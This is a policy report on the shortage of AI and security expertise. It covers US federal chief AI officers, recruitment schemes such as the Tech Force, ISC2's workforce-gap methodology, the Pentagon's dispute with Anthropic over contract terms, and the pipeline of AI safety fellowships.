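Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, argue that the Trump administration judges chief AI officers mainly by how well they get systems into use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) supports this, describing the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Denford and colleagues also report that 89% of the council's members under Trump came from government jobs, compared with 19% under Biden. That comparison is weak because it uses the current jobs of Trump's nine members but the previous jobs of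 Biden's 17.

The new role creates a conflict for chief AI officers, who are supposed to promote AI but are also the only people who can waive its safeguards or exempt a pilot project from them. An officer who uses those powers freely will probably look more successful, at least until something goes wrong.

### The talent surge, the cuts and the Tech Force

President Biden started an "AI talent surge" with an executive order in October 2023. The Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reports the first results. Agencies hired more than 150 people in five months, and special programmes for technologists expected to add 94 by the summer. Agencies planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025 and said they needed over 350 beyond that.

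These figures overstate the number of AI specialists because they include "AI-enabling" staff such as lawyers, programme managers and recruiters. The shortage also went beyond vacant posts. In a small survey of 161 federal employees, more than half said their organisation did not have the right positions to build, manage or buy AI.

It is unclear how many of the 500 planned recruits started work, because the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce in early 2025. Agencies can dismiss people most easily during probation, which can last up to three years, and many of the AI specialists had arrived less than a year before. Two of the government's main technology teams, the US Digital Service and 18F, lost staff. Brookings could not determine how many of the new AI specialists left, but it found that job advertisements explicitly asking for AI skills fell from about 27 a month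 in 2024 (318 in total) to about 10 a month between the start of 2025 and April 2026 (160 in total).

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of Wang's co-authors, had warned that the surge could become a "talent blip", according to Stanford Law School. He worried that the government had not forecast how many AI staff it needed or created a job category for them. After the cuts, Taka Ariga, a former AI chief at OPM, doubted that agencies still had the people to carry out OMB's new rules, according to FedManager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk*.

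CISA helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure from hackers. Axios reported in June 2025 that roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, had left since January. Its first chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, had resigned that February. CISA was also late to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but Anthropic and the White House controlled who could use it, so the delay is weak evidence about the ability of CISA's staff. CISA still needs specialists, because the executive order of June 2026 requires it to help measure how well AI models can hack.

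In December 2025 the administration started recruiting again through the US Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for one or two years. The first group was supposed to have 1,000 members. In November 2026 the director of OPM, Scott Kupor, put the total at 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Curi's *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems* (2026) reports that the goal is still 1,000 by the end of the year. To meet it, OPM would have to recruit as many people in six weeks as it had in the previous eleven months.

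| Programme | Target | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| AI talent surge (October 2023) | About 250 by summer 2024, then over 500 more by September 2025 | More than 150 by the end of March 2024 |
| US Tech Force (December 2025) | 1,000 by the end of 2026 | About 500 by mid-November 2026 |

More than 35,000 people approached the Tech Force in its first month, or 70 for every engineer it has taken on, although many may have been unsuitable. The Pentagon launched its own branch, the "War Force", in June (Graham (2026), *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). It is seeking hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data (Jamison (2026), *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). Kupor now plans separate tracks for other departments (Robles (2026), *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*).

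Much of this resembles what the previous administration did. Biden's officials also used shared job postings, student job sites and special technology programmes (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). One of those programmes, the US Digital Corps, survived the cuts and graduated its largest class in July. Kupor told the graduates that the government "has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

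The new recruits will help agencies build and test systems, but few are likely to approve one soon. Newhouse (2026) reports in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* that OPM wants at least a third of all outside hires to be early in their careers. Tech Force members also leave after two years at most. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* suggests that permanent staff who dislike a project can wait for them to leave. The Digital Corps is better designed in this respect because its two-year fellowships lead to permanent jobs.

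### What stops an expert from joining

Suppose that an agency wants to hire an engineer from a leading AI company, where even the median software engineer earns more than $500,000. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, explains what the agency can offer. To the $195,200 at the top of the main federal pay scale, it can add a yearly bonus of up to 25%, or up to 50% if OPM agrees, but total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600:

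- with a 25% bonus, $195,200 × 1.25 = $244,000
- with a 50% bonus, $195,200 × 1.5 = $292,800, which the cap reduces to $250,600.

OPM's approval for the larger bonus is therefore worth only $6,600 to this engineer. OPM can lift the cap for posts it considers critical, and could do so for some AI jobs.

Conflict-of-interest rules may be a bigger financial problem for an engineer than pay. The rules can force a new official to sell most of their shares in technology companies, and an engineer who joined a successful AI company early may own shares worth many times the government salary. Someone who wants to serve for only a year has little reason to give them up.

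An engineer who accepts these terms still has to wait. In ordinary federal recruitment, officials score and rank all applicants under detailed rules. Agencies can skip much of this for AI jobs until 2028, but at most a third of AI job advertisements have used a faster route. Even the faster routes usually take three to six months, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*. The people in charge of hiring often know too little about AI to recognise a good candidate quickly.

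For secret work, the engineer also needs a security clearance. The lowest useful level typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get these clearances, which excludes many AI experts living in the United States. Past drug use can also disqualify people or put them off applying.

Higher pay would therefore help only with the first of these problems. A specialist willing to work for $250,000 might still refuse to sell their shares, or might take another job before the clearance arrives.

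### Two plans for borrowing experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is concerned with emergencies, such as the theft of a frontier model or a hidden flaw in software that runs part of the power grid. It thinks the government would need outside experts within days or weeks. In the full report, which LawAI has republished, IAPS examines three existing ways to bring them in and finds a problem with each:

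- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an expert's employer can share the cost, but companies cannot take part.
- An agency can appoint experts from companies as consultants, but they may not do work that its regular employees already do.
- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but the employer cannot share the cost.

Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would recruit experts from companies, universities and non-profits in advance, give them security clearances, and train them together. In a crisis, it would call them up for short periods as "special government employees", a legal status for temporary officials. They would get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. IAPS also recommends that agencies list the AI experts they already have and sign "zero-hour" contracts to keep outside specialists on call.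 It also supports faster clearances, new hiring powers and better recruiters, but thinks only the reserve corps might be enough on its own.

The plan would fix the delays by recruiting and vetting people before they are urgently needed. It would help less with conflicts of interest. If a reservist from OpenAI had to judge a flaw in an Anthropic model, rival companies and the public would have little reason to trust the result. Companies may also refuse to release their best people when they need them most, and non-citizens still could not do classified work.

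A reserve corps would probably not have changed the June order against Anthropic, since the Commerce Department seems to have barely used the experts it already had at CAISI. Reservists might have helped in the talks that followed, but only if officials had listened to them.

Mahmood's plan for AFPI is meant for everyday work as well. He proposes a Tech Force Reserve whose members could keep their private jobs while working for the government for up to 130 days a year, also as special government employees. The Pentagon would try it first, with $100 million from Congress for pay and security clearances. This would let the government employ people who could not afford to leave their companies.

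David Sacks's time as the president's part-time AI adviser shows both the appeal and the difficulty of this arrangement. He stayed at his venture capital firm while he served, and GovCIO Media reports that he stepped down in March 2026 after using up his 130 days. The government got an experienced investor whom it probably could not have hired full-time, but he was advising on an industry in which his firm invests. Such conflicts are a much greater concern with a reservist who helps decide which company's model an agency should buy than with one who fixes the agency's software.

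Mahmood's other main proposal is a special hiring power for "Highly Qualified AI Experts". The head or chief AI officer of each agency could appoint up to 20 people without following the usual hiring rules or pay ranges, as the Pentagon can already do for a limited number of experts. If the 24 largest agencies each appointed 20, they would have 480 experts, almost as many people as the Tech Force has recruited so far, and the experts would probably be more senior.

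This proposal directly addresses slow hiring and low pay, but it doesn't change the rules on shares or the wait for clearances. It also makes patronage easier, because an agency head could give a well-paid post to a political ally and call that person an AI expert. Congress could reduce that danger with little downside by copying the technical interviews and the limits on the number of posts that Britain's regulator requires of AISI.

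Mahmood also wants Congress to spend $50 million to cover a third of each Tech Force member's salary. For 1,000 members, that is $50,000 each, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. The subsidy would reduce what agencies pay for each recruit but would not make the jobs more attractive to recruits.

Neither plan gives the experts any power over decisions. Under OMB's rules, an agency could fill all 20 posts and still let a programme manager ignore the experts' advice and sign off on the risk. A simple remedy would be to require an expert's signature as well for the most dangerous uses.

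### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

OMB's rules do not cover AI in national security systems, so the Pentagon decides for itself how to use AI in military operations. Its AI office is headed by Cameron Stanley, who previously ran Project Maven, a military AI programme, and worked at Amazon's cloud business. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary but now comes under the chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Some analysts feared this would weaken the office, but Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, said it could now work faster (Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026)).

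By early 2026 the US military was using Anthropic's Claude. Brookings cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude was used in the attack on Venezuela and the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro, through a contract with the software company Palantir. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing at the time about what Anthropic's terms should allow.

Anthropic wanted to rule out using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. Dario Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he in effect claimed the right to decide what his company would sell. He argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI surveillance could do.

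The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Its officials said they had no interest in either use Anthropic wanted to exclude, but that a supplier should not be able to limit the armed forces beyond what the law requires. A commander cannot call a software company during an operation to ask what its contract means.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. When it refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

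Both sides had a reasonable argument about who should decide. Elected governments are responsible for defence, and it would be strange if the chief executive of a private company could decide how a country fights. But a company is normally free to turn down a contract, and Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how often its model makes mistakes. The supply chain designation is much harder to defend, because the Pentagon could have switched suppliers without treating Anthropic as a security threat.

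More technical staff at the Pentagon would have helped with only part of this dispute. They could have tested whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon, but they couldn't have settled whether a supplier may refuse uses that the law permits. Hegseth and Amodei each answered that question in his own favour. Congress could settle it instead by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law, binding both the Pentagon and its suppliers. The president has so far concentrated on speed. In June he told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with the companies that make it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

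## Security and AI governance staff: how large the shortage is

When a hospital, bank or power company wants to connect an AI system to its own computers, its security staff judge whether attackers could misuse it. AI governance staff check that the planned use is lawful, tested and supervised. Some of these people can refuse approval, but many only advise the executive who decides. ISC2, a professional body that certifies security staff, estimated in 2024 that the world needed about 4.8 million more of them. It stopped publishing the estimate a year later, and most evidence from job adverts and official surveys suggests that the shortage is smaller and more specific.

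### How ISC2 reached 4.8 million

ISC2 called its figure the "workforce gap". ISC2 (2024) gives the formula:

workforce gap = (jobs employers would like to have over the next 12 months − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

The formula starts from the number of staff employers would like to have. ISC2 (2025) later described the measure as based on the "perceived number of additional people needed", so a post could count even if nobody had agreed to fund it.

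Suppose a hospital has a security team of 10. The team's manager thinks it needs 15 people, but the finance director will pay for only 11, so the hospital advertises one post. The shortage is five by ISC2's method and one by a count of job adverts. Both figures are correct, because ISC2's method includes the four other people the manager thinks the team needs but the hospital won't pay for.

The two methods diverge further once newcomers enter the sum. If 1,000 hospitals were in this position, they would want 5,000 more people and advertise for 1,000. Suppose also that 800 more people enter the field that year than leave it:

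- by ISC2's method, 5,000 − 800 = 4,200
- counting only funded posts, 1,000 − 800 = 200.

The first figure differs from the number of unfilled jobs by a factor of 21. Training more people would not close most of the staffing gap, because the hospitals have no money to hire them.

ISC2 also extrapolated heavily from limited data. It built its US estimate from its own survey, official statistics that it adjusted to fit its definitions, and projections from earlier years. It then used the US result as the baseline for other countries, most of which had no reliable outside figures. The 2024 total, which Government Technology gives as 4,763,963, is much more precise than this method justifies.

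ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) puts the existing global workforce at 5.5 million. The gap is almost as large, but it includes China and India, which ISC2 left out of the workforce figure for lack of reliable data. Comparing the two figures therefore does not reliably show how much the profession has to grow.

The estimated gap also grew as the profession did. In 2019, ISC2 estimated a workforce of 2.8 million and a gap of 4.07 million, according to Security Magazine's *Cybersecurity Workforce Needs to Grow 145% to Close Skills Gap* (2019). Over the next five years, its workforce estimate rose by 2.7 million and its gap estimate by 0.7 million. Changes in method may explain part of this, and attacks also became more common. But a security manager who gets two more people may well see work for another three, and because the gap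 measures how many people managers want, it will keep growing with their ambitions.

Other organisations get quite different numbers. The consulting firm BCG put the 2024 workforce at 7.1 million and unfilled jobs at 2.8 million. NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, pointed out in its *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) that such estimates came from private companies and administrative records, with a mix of methods and definitions.

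### What ISC2 measures now

ISC2 did not publish an estimate of the workforce gap in 2025. It explains in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) that respondents had come to regard missing skills as a bigger problem than missing people. Bradbury (2024) reported in *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros* that the 2024 estimate had angered many security professionals who could not find work, but ISC2 does not mention this criticism among its reasons.

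The 2025 study surveyed 16,029 people responsible for security at their workplaces. They reported slightly better staffing than the year before. The share who said they had the right number of staff rose from 30% to 34%, and 4% said they had too many. The share reporting a significant shortage fell to 19%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge*.

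The results on skills were worse. The share of respondents whose teams had critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% in 2024 to 59%. AI was the most common need (41%), followed by cloud security (36%). ISC2 also reports that 95% of teams lack at least one skill, but that figure means little because almost any team would like to be better at something.

A quarter of respondents said their organisation had put underqualified or inexperienced people into roles because of skills shortages. Respondents blamed a lack of money about as often as a lack of skilled candidates: 30% said they could not find people with the right skills, 29% lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10% could find the right people but not afford them. In the previous year, 36% of organisations had cut their security budgets, 39% had frozen hiring and 24% had laid off security staff.

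Most of ISC2's respondents were already established in their careers. Only 5% were junior staff and 3% were out of work, while 46% made hiring decisions, alone or as part of a team. The study is good evidence of what managers find difficult, but it provides little evidence of how beginners fare.

The headline of ISC2's next annual study, released on 9 December, was about the "uncertainty and opportunity" that AI creates for the workforce (ISC2, 2026).

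### Adverts, pay and official surveys

American employers posted 235,786 security jobs between January and September 2026, according to the staffing firm CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026). That was 26.4% fewer than the 320,210 CyberSN counted in the same months of 2025. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) explains that 2025 was an unusually good year and that the 2026 count was only about 4% below that of 2024. The 2026 count was still the lowest in the four years that CyberSN has tracked.

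The fall in job adverts is hard to reconcile with millions of jobs that employers are trying and failing to fill. But it does not prove that employers have all the people they need, because an employer with a hiring freeze stops advertising even when its team badly needs help.

Britain has the most useful official figures. *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, which Ipsos and Perspective Economics produced for AISI's parent department, estimates that 143,000 people work in cyber security in the UK and that the country falls short by 3,800 people a year, or 2.7% of that workforce. The 2023 edition put the shortfall at 11,100. The report defines the gap as the annual shortfall in people entering the labour market, so it is closer to the count of funded posts in the hospital example than to ISC2's wish list.

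Even the number of people already doing the work is uncertain. ISC2 put Britain's security workforce at 349,360 in 2024, more than twice the government's figure. ISC2 probably uses a wider definition, since its surveys include IT managers, project managers and network administrators. ITPro's *‘Really positive signs’* reports that British security jobs have tripled since 2021, according to the security company Socura. The government's researchers found growth of only 2% to 5% a year.

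British adverts for jobs in which security is the main task fell by 33% in 2024, to an average of 2,698 a month. Yet in July 2026, the Department for Business and Trade (2026) wrote on an official blog that demand for skilled security staff was "far greater than supply", citing a 2025 report that nearly half of British businesses had a basic skills gap. The government's own labour market survey found the same (49%). In that survey, a basic skills gap means that a business struggles with tasks such as setting up a firewall or detecting malicious software. Many of these businesses may have no security specialist and no plan to hire one. The skills gap is a serious weakness for a small clinic that has just bought an AI system, but it does not show that businesses are trying and failing to recruit security staff.

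Public bodies did much better on this measure, with 14% reporting a basic gap and 21% an advanced one, such as in analysing malicious code. This may be partly because 58% of public bodies outsourced some of their security.

Pay and hiring difficulty give mixed evidence of a shortage. Most respondents to ISC2's 2025 study had not received the large rises we would expect if employers were competing for millions of missing people. In the past year, 20% had received no rise, 57% had received between 1% and 9%, and 20% had received more than 10%. Pay is a weaker test in hospitals and public bodies, where managers often cannot raise it even when posts are vacant. Employers did have trouble filling some posts. In the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2023*, they described 37% of vacancies as hard to fill, down from 44% a year earlier.

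### Experienced people and beginners

Critics accuse employers of creating the shortage themselves by cutting budgets, asking for years of experience and turning away beginners. The British figures give this considerable support. The share of job adverts open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 17% in 2024, and 63% specified two to six years. At security companies, 52% of recruits already worked in security and only 15% were starting their careers.

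A rough sum shows how this affects beginners. About 6,000 graduates, 2,500 people from private training and certification, and 600 apprentices enter the British security labour market each year:

- newcomers: 6,000 + 2,500 + 600 = 9,100
- adverts open to beginners: 2,698 × 12 × 17% = about 5,500.

That is about five newcomers for every three job adverts. The comparison is inexact because one advert can cover several posts, some graduates take jobs with other titles, and the figures come from different years. It is still strong evidence that enough people want to enter the profession, at least in Britain.

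Employers reply that they need people who can work unsupervised. A beginner cannot usually decide whether an AI system should have access to patient records, and a hospital with three security staff may have nobody free to teach one. *Insights on Entry-Level Cyber Workforce Preparedness*, from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, presents a survey in which 85% of security decision-makers said most students were not ready for such work straight after high school. That result is unsurprising and is weak evidence about graduates. In the British survey, which offers better evidence, 28% of security companies reported technical skills gaps among people they already employed, up from 18% in the 2021 edition.

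The preference for experience also seems to be growing. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) summarises an analysis of job adverts in the G7 countries, in which senior roles grew by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%. AI skills appeared in 28.5% of adverts, twice the share of a year before. This growth is hard to reconcile with CyberSN's count, since the United States is the largest G7 economy. The analysts probably used different data or definitions from CyberSN's, so the gap between senior and junior growth is more believable than either growth rate.

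Both sides can be right. Experienced people are scarcer than beginners, partly because employers trained too few beginners some years ago. Only 66% of ISC2's respondents expected to stay with their organisation for two more years, so each employer has a reason to leave the training to others. A bank that spends two years training a graduate may then lose them to a competitor. CISA's cuts in 2025 probably put some experienced people back on the job market, though.

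### Does AI that finds flaws raise or lower the need?

AI models such as Mythos can now find software flaws much faster than people, and attackers can use such models too. SC Media reports that the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that organisations have months, not years, to prepare for the risks of frontier models.

After a flaw is found, somebody has to check that the report is correct, decide how urgent it is, obtain or write a fix, test it and install it. AI can help with every step, but a hospital still cannot restart its scanners whenever a fix arrives, and a power company has to make sure the fix does not stop the plant.

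The effect on how many staff are needed depends on whether the number of flaws rises faster than the time spent on each one falls. Suppose a bank deals with 40 serious flaws a month and each takes four hours, for a total of 160 hours, or about one full-time person. If AI triples the number of flaws and halves the time for each, the bank has 120 flaws at two hours each, which takes 240 hours, or about one and a half people. With that many flaws, it needs fewer people than before only if the time per flaw falls below 80 minutes.

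ISC2 (2026) asked 856 security professionals in May how AI had changed their work. Of these, 65% were spending more time deciding when to trust its recommendations, and 63% were spending more time checking its output. Hands-on work had hardly changed overall, with 35% spending less time on it and 32% spending more. Respondents recommended patching continuously instead of in occasional batches to handle the surge in flaws that AI finds. ISC2 surveyed only people who use AI at work and asked for their impressions, so the results cannot show how many staff an organisation needs. But they fit the idea that AI saves time on routine tasks and creates more work for people who can judge its output.

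That would worsen the mismatch between beginners and experienced staff. In the same survey, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year, and only 12% said it had increased it. Beginners used to learn by checking alerts and analyzing logs, work that AI tools increasingly do. Respondents were divided on whether AI had reduced hands-on learning where they worked, with 37% saying it had and 36% saying it had not. More than half (53%) expected new kinds of entry-level work.

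Employers may also fund AI tools with money that could have gone to staff. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) reports that AI has become the main driver of new security spending, although total budgets have barely grown. The need for experienced staff will probably rise over the next year or two, while old software still contains many flaws that AI can find. The longer-term need is much less certain, because AI may also become able to test and install repairs safely.

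### Who pays for the figures, and which claims survive

Most of the organisations that report a shortage sell something that would relieve it. ISC2 was developing an AI security certificate in July 2026 (Dubie, *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification*, 2026). The SANS Institute, which sells security training, announced its survey under the title *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) and argued that the real crisis is what existing teams do not know. Cisco, which sells security products, hosts *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*, the source of the G7 figures.

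| Source | Who produced it | Possible interest | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, 2025 | ISC2 | Sells certification | 59% of teams have critical or significant skills needs |
| SANS Institute, 2026 | A training company | Sells courses | 60% of organisations say their teams lack the right skills |
| CyberSN, 2026 | A staffing firm | Earns money from hiring | US adverts down 26.4% in a year |
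| SC Media, 2026 | The AI Workforce Consortium, with survey results from Cisco | Cisco sells security products | AI skills in 28.5% of G7 adverts |
| UK government, 2025 | Two research firms, paid by the government | The government runs skills programmes | Annual shortfall of 3,800 people |

CyberSN's finding carries extra weight because a staffing firm would benefit from reporting a busy market. ISC2 and SANS sell training, so their claim that employers need better-trained staff rather than more staff deserves more suspicion. Their interest does not make the claim false, however, and the British survey of security companies found a similar skills gap, which makes the claim more credible.

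The evidence does not support the claim that employers have millions of jobs they cannot fill. ISC2's workforce gap has never measured unfilled jobs, and job adverts are evidence against the claim. There is also no good evidence of a shortage of beginners.

The evidence is much better for a shortage of experienced people, particularly those who understand AI and cloud systems, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how large that shortage is. The British shortfall of 3,800 is the best official figure for people of all levels, but it relies on data from 2024 and earlier, before models like Mythos.

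There is also strong evidence that part of the shortage consists of posts that employers never created. In ISC2's survey, 33% of respondents said their organisation did not have the budget to staff its team adequately. Security staff may overstate how many colleagues they need, but they also know better than the finance director which systems nobody is monitoring.

### AI governance staff and boards

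AI governance is a newer occupation with less settled job titles, so its shortage is even harder to measure. A rough indication comes from adverts for jobs in governance, risk and compliance teams, which track an organisation's risks and answer to auditors, regulators and boards. Zorz reports that these jobs rose from 9.4% of American security adverts in 2023 to 14.8% in 2026, or about 35,000 adverts in nine months.

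Much of that increase came from lawyers specialising in privacy and security, the only one of the ten largest job categories with more adverts than in 2025. A lawyer can tell a bank whether it may use an AI system to assess loans, but checking whether the assessments are any good takes technical knowledge, which AI security engineers are more likely to have. Adverts for these engineers more than tripled but still numbered only about 2,400, or 1% of all security adverts, in a country with thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities.

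The workload gives another rough measure. Suppose a hospital group uses 120 AI tools, a first review of each takes five working days, a yearly check takes two, and a full-time reviewer works 220 days a year:

- first year: 120 × 5 = 600 days, or 2.7 people
- later years: 120 × 2 = 240 days, or 1.1 people, plus reviews of new tools.

If the group gives the job to its privacy officer for one day a week, the officer has about 44 days in the first year, enough to review eight or nine tools. The other 111 or so either wait or go into use unreviewed. The same calculation suggests that much of the need is a temporary backlog, which the group could clear with borrowed or contract staff. Like the privacy officer in this example, most of the US government's chief AI officers also hold another job.

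Responsibility is also unclear when something goes wrong. In ISC2's May survey, half of respondents said human decision-makers are responsible when an action recommended by AI turns out badly. Another 21% said it depends on how serious the error is, and 18% said responsibility was ambiguous or had no clear owner. In the same survey, 24% said their employers often or very often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the system produced it. The respondents are security professionals, who probably understand these systems better than most of their colleagues do. More staff would give them time to check the output, but would not settle who is responsible.

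Boards need enough knowledge to question what these staff tell them. Counting directors with AI experience would be a crude measure of that knowledge, because a company can describe anyone who once ran a software business as an AI expert. The count would also miss a director with a background in medicine or engineering who knows how to read a test result. The chair in the drug-dosing example didn't need a computer science degree, because she or he only had to ask about the 80 disputed orders.

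Among organisations in the British survey that outsourced some of their security, 40% of charities, 23% of businesses and 13% of public bodies were not confident they could assess whether suppliers gave value for money. This is indirect evidence of how well organisations can judge specialists. Judging an AI supplier is probably harder, since security services have existed for decades and buyers have had time to learn from one another. An organisation that cannot tell a good supplier from a bad one will also struggle to recognise a good candidate for its own governance post, so spending more on hiring could add staff without improving the advice it gets.

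## Where more qualified people could come from

Fellowships in AI safety and AI policy will probably train more people in 2026 than the whole field employed in 2025. Employers still struggle to fill senior posts, and most fellows will need years of experience before they can make critical AI decisions. Experienced people from other fields might be ready sooner. Companies could also lend staff to governments, and AI systems could do some of the experts' work.

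### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety, such as testing models and finding ways to control them, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical tasks. The same author estimated a total of 400 people for 2022.

The author listed organisations and guessed the size of each from its website, LinkedIn and published work. The total is probably too low, because it includes only 75 people at AISI, which reported about 250 staff that year, and 50 at the EU AI Office, which had more than 125, though some of those staff do other work. One reader noticed that the author had repeatedly raised the figures for earlier years, and calculated that the true number for the whole field could be 50–100% higher than the latest count, or 1,650 to 2,200 people. The author replied that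 a change of method explained part of the revision, so the undercount may be smaller.

The leading companies have few of these people. The 2025 count includes only about 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which is plausible for the companies but too low for the whole field.

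### What the fellowships produce

GovAI, a research institute in London, runs a three-month fellowship in which people new to AI policy carry out a supervised research project. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 74 full-time fellows for 2025 in one place and 81 "seasonal fellows" in another, without explaining the difference. GovAI received 18,000 applications that year, so it accepted fewer than one in 200. It planned to take about 100 fellows in 2026.

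MATS, a non-profit in California and London, mostly trains technical researchers. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports about 120 offers for summer 2026 from 2,210 completed applications, or roughly one in 18. In summer 2022, MATS accepted a third of applicants, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS moved to three intakes a year in 2026. Interest in legal work has grown even faster, with LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* reporting 9.5 times as many fellowship applications as in 2024.

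Most fellows seem to stay in the field at first. About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later, and MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that about 80% of 647 people from nine fellowships were working in AI safety. Clay warns that this figure is only a rough guide, because the sample covers people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn and there was no formal definition of AI safety work. About 11% of the group had gone on to another fellowship, so some of those counted as staying in the field were still in training.

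Retention this high is unlikely to last. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships in 2026, plus perhaps several hundred in policy. If 80% of the technical fellows stayed, they would need 1,600 to 2,000 jobs. In the 2025 count, the field had 1,100 people and was growing by only 20–30% a year, which would add 220 to 330 jobs. Even if the field were twice that size because of undercounting, there would be no new job for most of these fellows. Some already have jobs, and others will be counted twice because they attend two programmes, but many will probably have to look elsewhere. Hospitals, banks and government departments could employ them, but would have to create suitable posts.

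The fellowships closest to critical decisions place people inside government. The Horizon Fellowship pays for one or two years of full-time work in federal agencies, Congress or think tanks in Washington. It had more than 85 fellows and alumni by mid-2025, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. TechCongress similarly places technologists in congressional offices. A fellow in Congress can draft a committee's questions for an official like Jeffrey Kessler, but the committee's members decide what to do about his answers.

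Nobody has published a count of how many alumni of any of these programmes hold posts with real authority. GovAI alumni have gone to AISI, Google DeepMind and the US Senate, among other places, but an alumnus at Google DeepMind might be a junior researcher or might sit on the forum that approves releases. GovAI has built its first full database of alumni careers, so it could publish a count for its own alumni. The total across the programmes is probably small, because most of them are young and mostly recruit people early in their careers.

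### Are senior people really scarce?

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. They said that technical organisations struggled to grow mainly because they lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations with money to spare therefore don't create junior posts, or hire only people who need almost no supervision.

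The interviewees wanted people who had worked in government for policy roles. Many candidates with good technical skills did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. But Teichman interviewed fewer policy employers, and Zurek found almost no other public information on what those employers need. Zurek's review also lists research managers, heads of operations and experienced political operators as hard to find.

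METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to become many times larger but could not find the people. It had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to the Chinese news site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Higher pay might attract a few people from the leading companies, but METR already pays about twice what a US agency normally can.

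These accounts come from employers, who may be turning away people they could use. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and with seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the next stage, yet some posts in the field stayed empty for months. Other employers had the opposite experience, including one who found that people with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials.

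MATS's own figures also give some reason to doubt that supervisors are scarce. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Some of the rejected applicants may have been too junior, and advising a fellow for ten weeks is much easier than managing an employee. Still, a field with a severe shortage of supervisors might be expected to use more of the people who apply.

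Senior people seem truly scarce for work like METR's, where an employer with money and a good reputation still cannot grow. For operations, communications and management, part of the problem is that employers cannot tell which experienced applicants would be good. The interviews are weak evidence of how common this is, because most of the professionals interviewed volunteered after reading an earlier article by the same authors about problems with hiring.

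### How long newcomers take

An invented example shows why training more newcomers would help slowly. Say 500 people finish a fellowship each year, 60% of them stay in the field, and 20% of those who stay are ready for a senior post after eight years:

500 × 60% × 20% = 60 people from each intake.

People who finish the programmes at the end of year one are ready for a senior post at the end of year nine, and the next intake is ready a year later. By the end of year ten, the programmes have trained 5,000 people, but only 120 of them are ready.

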